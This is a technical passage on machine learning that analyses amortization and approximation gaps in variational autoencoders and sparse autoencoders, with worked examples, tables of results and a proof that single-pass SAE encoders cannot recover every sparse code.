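### Whether to enlarge the encoder or restrict it

Widening the encoder reduced the amortization gap on training images in Cremer and colleagues' experiments, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* reports the opposite effect on test images. On MNIST, an encoder with three layers of 1,000 units had an inference gap of 11.32 nats, compared with 8.54 for one with two layers of 300 units, which has roughly an eighth of the weights. Both results can hold for the same encoder, because a larger network can fit its training images better and new images worse.

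Published results conflict on whether a larger encoder also harms the decoder. In Cremer et al.'s curves, the model with the larger encoder had about the same validation log p(x) as the flow model, so the harm seemed confined to inference. Shu et al. found that a large encoder also lowered test log p(x), by 0.5 nats with ordinary training and by 0.6 to 0.8 with importance-weighted training. (They describe the loss as more than 1 nat, which is true only relative to their regularised models.) The difference matters because better inference at test time can recover a loss in the ELBO but not a loss in log p(x).

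Choosing between the two kinds of advice for a particular model requires freezing the decoder and measuring L[q*] − L[q] on both training and unseen images. If the gap is large on both, the model needs a more capable encoder or longer training. If the gap is small on training images and large on unseen ones, the better options are noise, limits on the weights, earlier stopping or more data. The linear encoder that lost 43 nats on training images is an example of the first case, where further restrictions could only hurt.

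None of these studies reports both gaps for encoders of different sizes on one frozen decoder. Cremer and colleagues report frozen-decoder results for training images, and Zhang and colleagues report them for test images. Zhang and colleagues' results do show that overfitting can be reduced without shrinking the encoder, since the half-asleep method recovered 7 nats on MNIST. An encoder that trains partly on an endless supply of new images has less opportunity to memorise them, so extra capacity should be less risky. The held-out results of Pollastro and colleagues suggest that extra capacity may also help on unseen data without this kind of training.

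The choice also depends on what the VAE is for. Cremer and colleagues point out that encoder overfitting does not matter when inference on new data can be slow, because one can estimate log p(x) with AIS, optimise q for each image or retrain the encoder on held-out data. The only reason to restrict the encoder during training is then to get a better decoder.

### Refitting the encoder to new data

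Mattei and Frellsen argued in 2018 that such retraining should be a regular step when new data arrive. The decoder stays fixed while the encoder trains on the new observations, which need no labels. This addresses both overfitting to the old images and the harder case where the new data come from a different distribution.

*Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) applied the idea to VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST by refitting their encoders to MNIST digits. In the paper's proposed model, the decoder's variance has a regular structure that rewards the encoder for placing digits outside the latent region that clothing occupies. After refitting, the encoder placed them there, and the decoder's outputs reflected that it could not plausibly reconstruct a digit.

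An unfamiliar image can have a low ELBO because the model assigns it a low probability or because the encoder approximates its posterior poorly. Refitting the encoder makes the second cause less likely, so the ELBO becomes a better estimate of log p(x).

Refitting requires a batch of new data and further training. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) tries to prevent the problem instead. It argues that a single trained encoder makes "confidently wrong posterior inferences" on inputs unlike its training data, and replaces it with a distribution over encoder weights. Averaging over several encoders gives a broader approximation to the posterior where they disagree. The paper suggests this could also be seen as regularising the encoder.

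## How the decoder adapts to the encoder

A VAE's inference gap can shrink even if the encoder doesn't improve. The gap is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the decoder's posterior, and joint training changes both. If two decoders model the data equally well, the one whose posteriors the encoder can match has the higher ELBO, so training favors it.

Sometimes this adaptation doesn't worsen the model's fit to the data. For example, suppose a linear decoder with two latent dimensions has the form x = Wz plus noise of variance 1, where WᵀW has 9 on its diagonal and 8 off it. The inverse covariance of every posterior is I + WᵀW, with 10 on the diagonal and 8 off it. The correlation is as strong as in the worked example of the first section, so the approximation gap is again 0.511 nats. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees makes the new coordinates the scaled sum and difference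 of the old ones. Because the prior is rotationally symmetric, the rotation changes neither the prior nor p(x). But it makes the inverse covariance diagonal, with entries 18 and 2, so the gap becomes zero.

Other adaptations do change p(x), and then the model gets worse so that inference can get easier.

### Posteriors fit the family used in training

Cremer and colleagues looked for adaptation by swapping variational families after training. They froze the decoders of their Gaussian and auxiliary-flow models and fitted both kinds of distribution to each image. On the MNIST model trained with the flow, the best flow reached an ELBO of −90.38 nats and the best factorised Gaussian only −113.54. On the model trained with the Gaussian, the two were almost equal, at −90.80 and −91.23. The other datasets show the same pattern (all figures in nats):

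| Dataset | Family used in training | log p(x), estimated | Approximation gap, best Gaussian | Approximation gap, best flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | −89.80 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| MNIST | Flow | −88.94 | 24.60 | 1.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | −97.47 | 3.06 | 1.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flow | −97.41 | 35.05 | 1.69 |
| Binarised CIFAR | Gaussian | −816.90 | 14.75 | 3.29 |
| Binarised CIFAR | Flow | −820.56 | 41.06 | 1.60 |

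If the per-image optimiser stopped early, it could have inflated the large gaps somewhat, but an error of 20 nats or more is unlikely. The decoders clearly adapted, but it is much less clear that training with a Gaussian made the models worse. The flow-trained model's log p(x) was 0.86 nats higher on MNIST and 0.06 nats higher on Fashion-MNIST, but lower on CIFAR. As in the rotation example, decoders with very different posteriors fit the training images about equally well.

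Adaptation also helps explain why the amortization gap was so often larger than the approximation gap. The Gaussian models' posteriors had already become easier for a Gaussian to fit, which shrank the approximation gap.

A decoder with more capacity should have more freedom to adapt to the encoder. Cremer and colleagues trained MNIST decoders with 0, 2 and 4 hidden layers, and the approximation gaps were 3.90, 1.83 and 1.63 nats. The estimated log p(x) rose from −100.52 to −84.78 and −82.19, so the larger decoders modelled the training data better and had posteriors that were easier to approximate. However, a larger decoder overfitted more on Fashion-MNIST, as measured on held-out images.

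The training schedule matters as much as the family. During the warm-up phase, the objective for the models in the table was

    E_q[ log p(x,z) − λ log q(z|x) ],   with λ rising from 0 to 1

At λ = 0, the objective doesn't reward q for being spread out, so q tends to shrink to a point at the most probable z. The shape of the posterior around that point then has little effect on the objective, which is probably why the decoder can develop complicated posteriors during this phase. On the flow-trained MNIST model, the best flow beat the best Gaussian by 23.16 nats with the warm-up but by only 1.80 without it. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the warm-up reduced the advantage from 33.36 to 1.78 nats. So a flexible family allows non-Gaussian posteriors but does not guarantee them.

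### Bias comes from a gap that varies

Variational learning was known to bias models before VAEs existed. Turner and Sahani (2011) analysed this bias in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, which grew out of Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008). Write L(θ) for the average log-likelihood of a model with parameters θ, and G(θ) for its average inference gap. Training maximises L(θ) − G(θ), and at the maximum the slopes of L and G are equal. A gap of 1 nat that changes quickly with θ can therefore move the maximum a long way, while a gap of 100 nats that is the same for every θ doesn't move it at all. For learning, the best approximation is the one whose gap depends least on the parameters, even if another has a smaller gap.

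Their example is a time series with two steps and two independent hidden chains. Each hidden value at the second step is λ times the previous one plus noise, and each observation is the sum of the two chains plus noise. The true λ is 0.9, and the other parameters stay at their true values. Working their formulas through for unlimited data gives:

| Approximation to the posterior | Gap at λ = 0.9, nats | Estimate of λ |
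|---|---|---|
| All four hidden values independent | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Time steps independent | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Chains independent | 0.56 | 0.82 |

All three approximations underestimate λ, because a smaller λ means weaker correlations and a smaller gap. The first two have different gaps but give the same estimate, because the difference between their gaps doesn't depend on λ. When Turner and colleagues estimated the observation noise instead, the estimate was too low if they treated the time steps as independent and too high if they treated the chains as independent. The fully factorised approximation fell in between and could be the most accurate of the three, despite having the largest gap.

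This example has no encoder. Each q is the exact optimum within its family, so the bias comes entirely from the approximation gap. An amortization gap that varies with θ would bias the decoder in the same way.

### Models for which the encoder's family is exact

In *VAE Approximation Error*, Shekhovtsov, Schlesinger and Flach (2021) call a decoder consistent if the encoder's family contains the decoder's posterior for every x. They show that if the maximum-likelihood decoder is not consistent, the ELBO pulls training away from it and towards consistent decoders.

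Their main result covers encoders and decoders whose distributions belong to exponential families, which include factorised Gaussians and independent binary variables. In such a family, log q(z|x) depends on z through a fixed list of functions ψ(z), apart from a fixed term. For a Gaussian these are z and z². Similarly, log p(x|z) depends on x through a fixed list ν(x). A decoder is consistent only if

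    log p(x|z) = ν(x)ᵀ W ψ(z) + (a term in x only) + (a term in z only)

for some matrix W. A deep decoder network must therefore reduce to a linear function of ψ(z), and making either network deeper does not add any consistent models.

The simplest case has one latent dimension, one observed dimension, a standard Gaussian prior and a decoder x = g(z) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule gives

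    log p(z|x) = x g(z)/σ² − g(z)²/(2σ²) − z²/2 + (terms without z)

For this to be Gaussian, the right-hand side must be quadratic in z for every x. Subtracting the expressions for two values of x leaves a multiple of g(z), so g must be at most quadratic. If g contained a z² term, g(z)² would contain a z⁴ term that no other term could cancel. So g must be linear, g(z) = a + bz, and the model's distribution of x is a Gaussian with variance b² + σ². In this setting, a VAE with no inference gap for any x can only model Gaussian data.

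A VAE can come close to zero gap without a linear decoder, so this result is less restrictive than it sounds. If the noise is very low, each posterior is so narrow that a smooth g is nearly linear over it. Shekhovtsov and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider nearly deterministic models unnatural solutions for a VAE. They prove that other models with small gaps must be close to consistent ones, at least when x and z are discrete. Their bound is very loose, though. If ε is the gap and every posterior probability is at least α, the mean squared error in log p(x,z) is at most about ε/(2α²). With eight binary latent variables, α cannot exceed 1/256, so the gap would have to be below 0.00003 nats to keep this bound under 1.

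*Beyond Diagonal Covariance* (Sorrenson, Olischläger and colleagues, 2025) describes the restriction that remains with several latent dimensions and low noise. A factorised Gaussian fits well only if small changes in different latent dimensions move the decoder's output in nearly perpendicular directions. With two latent dimensions, a decoder can always achieve this locally by changing coordinates, without changing the surface it traces out in data space. With three or more, some surfaces have no such coordinates, so either a gap remains or the decoder represents a different surface. The proof assumes that training reaches a loss of zero, so it shows the direction in which training pushes the decoder but not where a real VAE ends up. In the paper's image experiments, allowing correlated Gaussians substantially improved the likelihood.

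### What the model can lose

Shekhovtsov and colleagues measured the damage in a case where they knew the true model, a mixture of four Gaussians in the plane. The latent variable says which of the four produced x. They wrote it as two bits and made the encoder treat the bits as independent. They first trained the encoder with the true decoder fixed, and then trained both together. The total loss relative to the best possible log-likelihood splits into two parts:

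    best log p(x) − ELBO  =  (best log p(x) − learned log p(x))  +  inference gap

| Stage | Log-likelihood | ELBO | Loss in the model | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True decoder, trained encoder | −3.65 | −3.74 | 0 | 0.09 |
| After joint training | −3.68 | −3.70 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Joint training removed more than three quarters of the inference gap but made the model worse by 0.03 nats. Although this loss is small, the learned boundaries between the four components looked quite different from the true ones. An encoder with independent bits can't split its probability between 00 and 11 without giving some to 01 and 10, so the decoder had moved apart the components whose codes differ in both bits.

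A second experiment used a generator of 64 × 64 face images as the true decoder. Joint training then raised the ELBO from about −364,500 to −5,900 nats, but the images became visibly less realistic, and the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ, rose from 0.13 to 77. However, the encoder's initial training had used the opposite direction of the KL divergence, so its very low starting ELBO was not the best a Gaussian encoder could achieve. Some of the loss of realism may come from that poor start rather than from the Gaussian family.

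*Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives a linear example in which a model that misrepresents the data has a lower loss (0.196) than the true model (0.532). The loss here is the model's divergence from the data plus the inference gap. The decoder matrix in this example has to be triangular, which rules out the free rotation described above. An unrestricted linear decoder could have removed the gap without changing p(x).

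Their follow-up, *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (2020), removes this limitation by using decoders flexible enough to represent the true model. Half of the training runs started from the true parameters, so a bad result in those runs could not be due to failing to find them. The VAEs still misestimated p(x) when the data were noisy samples around a strongly curved surface.

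*The Diffusion Encoder* reports a similar effect in one dimension. The data come from x = z² plus noise, so for large x the posterior has peaks at both √x and −√x. A VAE with a Gaussian encoder and a cubic decoder learned a mostly linear function, even though the cubic could represent z² exactly. A more flexible decoder could instead learn an increasing function of z that gives exactly the same distribution of x and, for large x and low noise, a posterior with a single peak. How much a restricted encoder hurts the model therefore depends on whether the decoder can represent an equivalent model with simpler posteriors.

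The encoder's pull on the decoder can also be useful. Shekhovtsov and colleagues trained VAEs with binary latent variables on 11,269 newsgroup posts. With 64 latent variables and an encoder that was linear in the word counts, the test loss was 392 nats with a linear decoder, 398 with one hidden layer and 406 with two. The linear model is consistent, and the deeper decoders overfitted. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) argues more generally that the pull can be useful in nearly deterministic VAEs, where the ELBO approaches the log-likelihood plus a regularising term that may help the model learn useful latent variables. In the rotation example, the likelihood is the same for every choice of latent axes, while the ELBO singles out one.

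### Reading a gap measured after joint training

The measurements in earlier sections freeze the trained decoder and estimate how much inference in it could improve. They measure the second term of the split above but not the first, the loss in the model itself, because the decoder has already adapted to the encoder before they begin. The same limitation applies to a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary is learned jointly with a weak encoder.

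Choosing a model by its gap alone can favor the wrong one. When Cremer and colleagues removed the warm-up on Fashion-MNIST, the gap shrank but the model became much worse.

For real data, nobody knows the best achievable log p(x), so the loss caused by a restricted encoder can only be estimated by training the same decoder architecture with different encoders. Their log p(x) is then compared on held-out data, using an estimator that doesn't depend on the encoder. If the model trained with the more flexible encoder scores higher, the difference is a rough lower limit on the loss caused by the restricted one, provided that both runs trained equally well.

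Yacoby and colleagues prevent the adaptation by first fitting the decoder, using an approximation to maximum likelihood, and then training the encoder. On the data from their linear example, this raised the test log-likelihood from −3.15 to −2.99 nats. The extra encoder updates proposed by He and colleagues left it at −3.15, as one would expect if the bias lies in the optimum itself and not in a lagging encoder. On data from a Möbius strip, however, fitting the decoder first did no better than an ordinary VAE, given the variation between runs.

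## What carries over to sparse autoencoders

Like a VAE, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses one encoder for all inputs and trains it together with a decoder. The inputs are activation vectors from a layer of another neural network, such as a language model. An SAE's encoder can fail to produce the best output for an input, as a VAE's can, but its output is a single vector rather than a distribution. Researchers also train SAEs to break activation vectors into interpretable parts, so fitting the data well is not the final goal.

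### Superposition and the dictionary

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as being written in French. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Only 512 directions can be mutually orthogonal in 512 dimensions, so more than 512 features must have overlapping directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) points out that exponentially more directions fit if small overlaps are allowed, and that the overlaps do little harm when few features are active at once.

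Sparsity also makes it possible to infer features from an activation vector. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions give the same vector, but often only one uses few directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million possible features, of which 100 are active. Ignoring constant factors, about 920 dimensions are enough to recover the active features, and language model activations often have several thousand.

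An SAE attempts this recovery in one pass:

    s = g(W x + b_enc)        encoder: activation x to sparse code s
    x̂ = D s + b_dec           decoder: sparse code to reconstruction

The columns of D are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. The sparse code s gives the strength of each direction, and the function g sets most of its entries to zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, TopK keeps only the k largest entries, and JumpReLU keeps only entries above a threshold. A dictionary can have many more directions than the activations have dimensions. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 directions for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

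*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard loss as ||x − x̂||² + λ||s||₁. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, multiplied by a constant λ. Halving the code and doubling the dictionary would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually fixes the length of each dictionary direction at 1. A TopK SAE needs no L1 penalty because its encoder limits the number of nonzero entries in the code.

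### Sparse coding and the SAE's gap

Sparse coding is an older method that has a dictionary but no encoder. It solves a separate problem for each input:

    minimise over s:   Q(s) = ||x − D s||² + λ ||s||₁

(The offset b_dec is left out here.) *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes this as a model with a parametric decoder and a non-parametric encoder. Since SAE codes are normally non-negative, a fair comparison also requires s ≥ 0.

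A standard solver, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), starts from s = 0 and repeats one update with step size η:

    s ← max(0,  s + 2η Dᵀ(x − D s) − ηλ)

Each update compares the unexplained part of x with every direction, adjusts the code accordingly, subtracts a small constant and sets negative entries to zero. The first update, from s = 0, is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, which is exactly the form of an SAE encoder. Later updates take into account what the code already explains, which a one-pass encoder cannot do.

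The SAE's amortization gap is the extra cost of the encoder's code:

    amortization gap = Q(encoder(x)) − min over s of Q(s)

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* uses this definition, which is as broad as the one Cremer and colleagues use. The natural version for a TopK SAE drops the penalty and compares the encoder's squared error with the lowest squared error achievable by any code with at most k nonzero entries.

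This gap is easier to measure than a VAE's because Q is convex when the dictionary is fixed. Any local minimum is then global, which is not always true for a VAE. For a TopK code, the search for the best k entries may also miss the optimum, which would make the measured gap too small.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a form of orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects directions and then computes their best strengths by least squares. In one setting, the two methods' selections overlapped by about 82%. Recomputing the strengths lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 and made inference 2.6 times slower.

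Inference-time optimisation applies the same idea to a finished SAE. It keeps the dictionary, discards the encoder and solves for each code.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose three features have unit directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. The inner product of any two is −0.5, and the three sum to zero. Any point in the plane other than the origin can be written in exactly one way as a non-negative combination of at most two of these directions, so the true code is always recoverable in principle.

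Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, with no bias and a ReLU. For an input with only the first feature active, x = d₁, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0).

Now let the true code be (1, 1, 0), so that x = d₁ + d₂. Vafaii and colleagues write the general form of what the encoder computes before the ReLU:

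    d_i · x = s_i + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) s_j

The sum is interference from the other active features. For the first feature it is −0.5, which reduces the result from 1 to 0.5. The second feature's result falls by the same amount, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but turn the single-feature code into (2, 0, 0).

With λ = 0.1, the costs are:

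| Code | Squared error | Penalty | Cost Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Per-input optimum (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| True code (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The amortization gap is 0.35 − 0.19 = 0.16. ISTA with a step size of 0.5 closes most of it quickly. The first two entries of its code are both 0.45 after one update, 0.675 after two and 0.87 after five.

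The optimum has a lower loss than the true code because slightly smaller strengths reduce the penalty by more than they increase the error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this systematic underestimation of the strengths "shrinkage".

The example also depends on requiring the code's entries to be nonnegative. Without that constraint, the code (0, 0, −0.95) would have a loss of only 0.0975, because x = −d₃. This code uses one direction instead of two, but it describes the activation as a negative amount of a feature that is not present.

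### From a posterior to a single point

The sparse coding objective follows from a latent variable model. Let each entry of s have a Laplace prior with density proportional to exp(−|s_j|/a), which has a sharp peak at zero, and let x equal Ds plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives

    −log p(s|x) = ||x − D s||² / (2σ²) + ||s||₁ / a + constant

Multiplying by 2σ² gives Q(s) with λ = 2σ²/a, apart from the constant. The code that minimises Q is therefore the most probable code given x, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. For non-negative codes, the prior is the positive half of the Laplace distribution and the penalty is the same. (Applied to many activations, the objective also treats their codes as independent.)

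*Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Velychko, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) describes MAP estimation as a limiting case of variational inference, in which q shrinks to zero width at a single code. The ELBO goes to minus infinity in this limit because it includes the entropy of q. For a Gaussian q in n dimensions, the entropy falls by 2.3n nats each time the width shrinks tenfold in every dimension. Sparse coding omits the entropy and keeps the remaining terms.

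It also loses a variance term. For a linear decoder and a q with mean μ and independent dimensions, the expected error is

    E_q ||x − D s||² = ||x − D μ||² + Σ_j ||d_j||² Var(s_j)

A point has no variance, so only the first term remains. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (2024) gives a case where the second term has the same form as an L1 penalty. The variance of a Poisson variable equals its mean, so when the directions have length 1, the second term is the sum of the means.

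The directions need a fixed length because the entropy has been removed. If q has a width, halving the codes and their widths while doubling the length of the directions lowers the entropy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, per latent dimension. If this rescaling is repeated, the loss of entropy eventually outweighs the reduction in the penalty. Without the entropy or a fixed length, the dictionary entries would grow without limit, as Velychko and colleagues note.

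Fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1 can help even when q has a width. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (Jiang and de la Iglesia, 2021) trained VAEs with a Laplace prior and a linear decoder on small patches of natural images. Without the constraint, 296 of the 450 directions stayed nearly unused and looked like noise, compared with 76 with it.

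MAP estimation discards the posterior's width, which can be substantial. In the three-direction example, a = 1 and σ² = 0.05 is one choice that gives λ = 0.1. With these values, the code (1.2, 1.2, 0.2) has about half the posterior density of the optimum, (0.9, 0.9, 0), and it reconstructs x perfectly because the three directions sum to zero. The optimum alone does not show that the third feature might be weakly active.

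### How far the VAE analysis applies

| | VAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | A distribution over latent variables | One sparse code |
| Optimum for one input | Highest ELBO within the variational family | Lowest cost Q |
| Amortization gap | Loss of ELBO, in nats | Increase in Q, in squared activation units |
| Approximation gap | Loss with the best member of the family | No direct counterpart |
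| What adapts to the encoder | The decoder and its posteriors | The dictionary |
| Aim | A high log p(x) | Directions that match the network's features |

The best code for an activation depends only on that activation and the dictionary, so a single function could return the best code for every input, as in a VAE. An SAE's encoder is usually too simple to be that function. O'Neill and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, an encoder consisting of a linear map followed by a nonlinearity always leaves some gap.

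The effect of joint training also carries over. An SAE's average loss equals the average of the lowest loss any codes could achieve with its dictionary, plus the average amortization gap, so training favors dictionaries that suit the encoder. Vafaii and colleagues describe how errors in the codes distort dictionary updates and how a poor dictionary limits what any inference method can recover.

The three-direction example shows how such a distortion arises. A gradient step on the dictionary moves each active direction towards the unexplained part of x, in proportion to that direction's strength in the code. With the encoder's code, the unexplained part is 0.5(d₁ + d₂) and the strengths are 0.5, so the step moves d₁ and d₂ towards their sum with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the optimal code, the weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The encoder's code therefore pulls the two directions towards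 each other almost three times as strongly as the optimal code does. The sideways pulls on each direction cancel out if all pairs of features are equally common, but not if the first two features occur together more often than the other pairs.

The approximation gap has no useful equivalent in sparse autoencoders, because a spike of zero width has an infinite divergence from any continuous posterior, whatever the input or dictionary. The amortization gap is finite, but its size in nats is not comparable to a VAE's, because it compares the posterior density at two points rather than two distributions. In the example with a = 1, dividing the gap of 0.16 by 2σ² gives 1.6 nats, so the encoder's code has e^−1.6, or about a fifth, of the optimum's posterior density.

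Some models with sparse codes keep a posterior. Vafaii and colleagues treat each feature as either on or off and infer a probability for each, using the negative ELBO as the loss. Their approximation assumes the features are independent given x. Features with overlapping directions are not, so the model has an approximation gap in the original sense.

Adding a posterior to an ordinary SAE is harder. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, made a TopK encoder return Gaussians, drew a sample and kept the 256 largest of its 2,048 entries. On activations from a one-layer language model, an ordinary TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance, while the sampled version, trained with a KL penalty, explained at most 33%. Removing the penalty raised this only to 35%, so sampling caused most of the loss. The noise was far larger than the difference between the smallest entry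 that TopK kept and the largest it dropped. Two passes over the same activation therefore selected sets of features that overlapped little more than random sets would.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that VAEs and SAEs also switch off unneeded latent dimensions differently. In a VAE, an unneeded dimension contains noise drawn from the prior. The decoder can ignore it by giving it a weight of zero, but that switches it off for every input. An SAE sets the dimension to exactly zero, which does not disturb the reconstruction, so the same dimension can be active for the next input. Lu and colleagues combine the two approaches by multiplying each sampled latent variable by one minus its standard deviation, which switches off dimensions that contain only noise.

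The largest difference from VAEs is that researchers want the SAE's directions themselves, so a change that lowers the loss but moves the directions away from the network's features is a failure. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited directions, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single direction each but would reveal nothing about how the network represents its inputs. In a VAE, a decoder that adapts to its encoder does not harm the model of the data if p(x) stays the same, as in the rotation example of the previous section.

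### Three sources of error in a code

If the true code is known, an SAE's code can be wrong for three reasons. The encoder may miss the optimum for its dictionary, the dictionary may be wrong, or the optimum may differ from the true code even with the right dictionary. Let ŝ be the encoder's code and s*(D) the optimum for dictionary D. After matching learned directions to true ones,

    ŝ − s_true = [ŝ − s*(D)] + [s*(D) − s*(D_true)] + [s*(D_true) − s_true]
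                   encoder          dictionary             objective

In the three-direction example, the dictionary is correct. Each of the first two entries is 0.5 too low. The encoder causes 0.4 of that error and the objective causes 0.1.

The differences add up as vectors, but their sizes may not add up. When only the first feature is active, the optimum is (0.95, 0, 0), while the encoder returns the true code, (1, 0, 0). The encoder's error of +0.05 cancels the objective's error of −0.05, so closing the encoder's amortization gap of 0.0025 would make the code less accurate.

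A wrong dictionary can make this effect stronger. Suppose training has replaced d₁ with d₁ + d₂, merging two features that often occur together. For the true code (1, 1, 0), an encoder that uses the learned directions returns (1, 0.5, 0), with a loss of 0.40. The optimum is (0.95, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.0975. Solving for the optimum removes a gap of 0.30 but doubles the distance from the true code, from 0.5 to 1.0. The merged dictionary's optimal loss is also lower than the correct dictionary's 0.19 on this input, but it is much higher when the first feature occurs alone (0.80 against 0.0975). Better inference therefore guarantees a lower loss but not a more accurate code.

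The objective's error can come from shrinkage, or from several sparse codes fitting the same activation, in which case the code that minimizes the objective may not be the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a standard condition that rules out multiple fits when codes have at most k nonzero entries. The dictionary must approximately preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, because the difference between two codes can have that many. The three directions in the plane fail this condition for k = 2, since they map (1, 1, 1) to zero. That is why (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation, and only the ban on negative entries excludes the second. The condition assumes that the dictionary is known and does not address whether the data determine it.

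Barin-Pacela and colleagues separate the sources of error by generating activations from a known dictionary and comparing three sets of codes. The first comes from the SAE's encoder, the second from a per-input solver with the SAE's dictionary, and the third from the same solver with the true dictionary. The difference between the first two measures the effect of the encoder, and the difference between the last two measures the effect of the dictionary. Any error left in the third set comes from the objective or from an imperfect solver. O'Neill and colleagues isolate the encoder either by training it directly on the true codes or by fixing the decoder to the true dictionary and training only the encoder.

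Both groups score the results with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches learned features to true ones and averages the absolute correlations between them. An MCC of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. Shrinking every code by the same factor leaves the MCC unchanged, so it can miss part of the objective's error, and a difference in MCC is not a difference in Q. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, however, use "amortisation gap" for the difference in how well the encoder and a per-input solver recover the true code. Unlike a gap defined by Q, theirs can be negative, as it is for the merged dictionary.

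For a real language model, nobody knows the true dictionary or codes. Researchers can still measure the encoder's gap in Q, because this requires only the trained SAE and a solver. They have to judge the other two errors using synthetic data or indirect tests, such as how well a few SAE features predict the topic of a text.

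## The view that the encoder limits sparse autoencoders

An SAE's encoder has no second pass to correct for interference between active features. O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when the dictionary is correct and a slower method could recover them all. The proof doesn't show how much accuracy real SAEs lose this way, or whether better inference would give better features.

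### Why one pass cannot recover every code

Let x = Ds, where D holds N directions in M dimensions and M is smaller than N. The codes are non-negative and have at most K nonzero entries, with K at least 2. O'Neill and colleagues assume that M is at least about K log(N/K) and that D satisfies the usual condition for sparse recovery, so a per-input solver could find every code. An SAE encoder without biases computes

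    ŝ = max(0, W x) = max(0, A s),   with A = W D

The number A_ij is the effect of feature j on entry i of the code. Now suppose that the encoder recovers every code exactly:

    1. Only feature j is active, at strength 1:        A_jj = 1, and A_ij ≤ 0 for every other i
    2. Features i and j are both active, at strength 1:  A_ii + A_ij = 1
    3. Step 1 also gives A_ii = 1, so:                  A_ij = 0

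Step 1 allows negative interference, because the ReLU removes it from inactive entries. Step 2 rules it out, because entry i is now active and negative interference would make it too small, as in the previous section's three-direction example. Repeating these steps for every pair shows that A must be the identity matrix, which has rank N. But A is the product of W and D, which share an inner dimension of M, so its rank is at most M. Since M is smaller than N, the encoder must get at least one code wrong.

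The published proof asks for recovery up to sign. Non-negative codes need the same steps and match what SAEs produce.

Adding a bias b_i doesn't help. The conditions for entry i become A_ii + b_i = 1 when feature i is alone and A_ii + A_ij + b_i = 1 when feature j joins it, so A_ij must still be zero. When only feature j is active, entry i receives only b_i, so b_i cannot be positive. A_ii is then at least 1, so A is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal and still has rank N.

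JumpReLU leaves entries above its threshold unchanged, so the same subtraction works. The threshold has to be below 1 for a feature of strength 1 to register, which keeps the diagonal positive.

TopK needs a slightly different argument because it normally keeps k entries, so the single-feature codes of step 1 may not occur. If feature strengths can vary, raising the strength of feature j while everything else stays the same must leave entry i unchanged, so A_ij is zero whenever i and j can be active together. If all active features always had the same strength, the rank of A could be as low as N − 1, which is still far above M for any realistic dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues left experiments with TopK and JumpReLU to future work.

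The theorem concerns the true code, while the previous section defined the amortization gap in terms of Q. A similar argument covers the code that minimises Q, provided that no two directions have an inner product larger than 1/3 in absolute value. For a given pair of sufficiently strong features, the L1 penalty lowers each strength by an amount that doesn't depend on the strengths. Changing the strength of feature j must therefore still leave entry i unchanged.

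### How large the error has to be

The proof needs only one slightly wrong code to reach a contradiction, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the gap is on average. O'Neill and colleagues explain that this is why it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can work. Those proofs assume random codes and an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary, and they show that the encoder finds the right set of active features with high probability. The theorem also covers only encoders that make a single pass, not those with more layers or repeated refinement.

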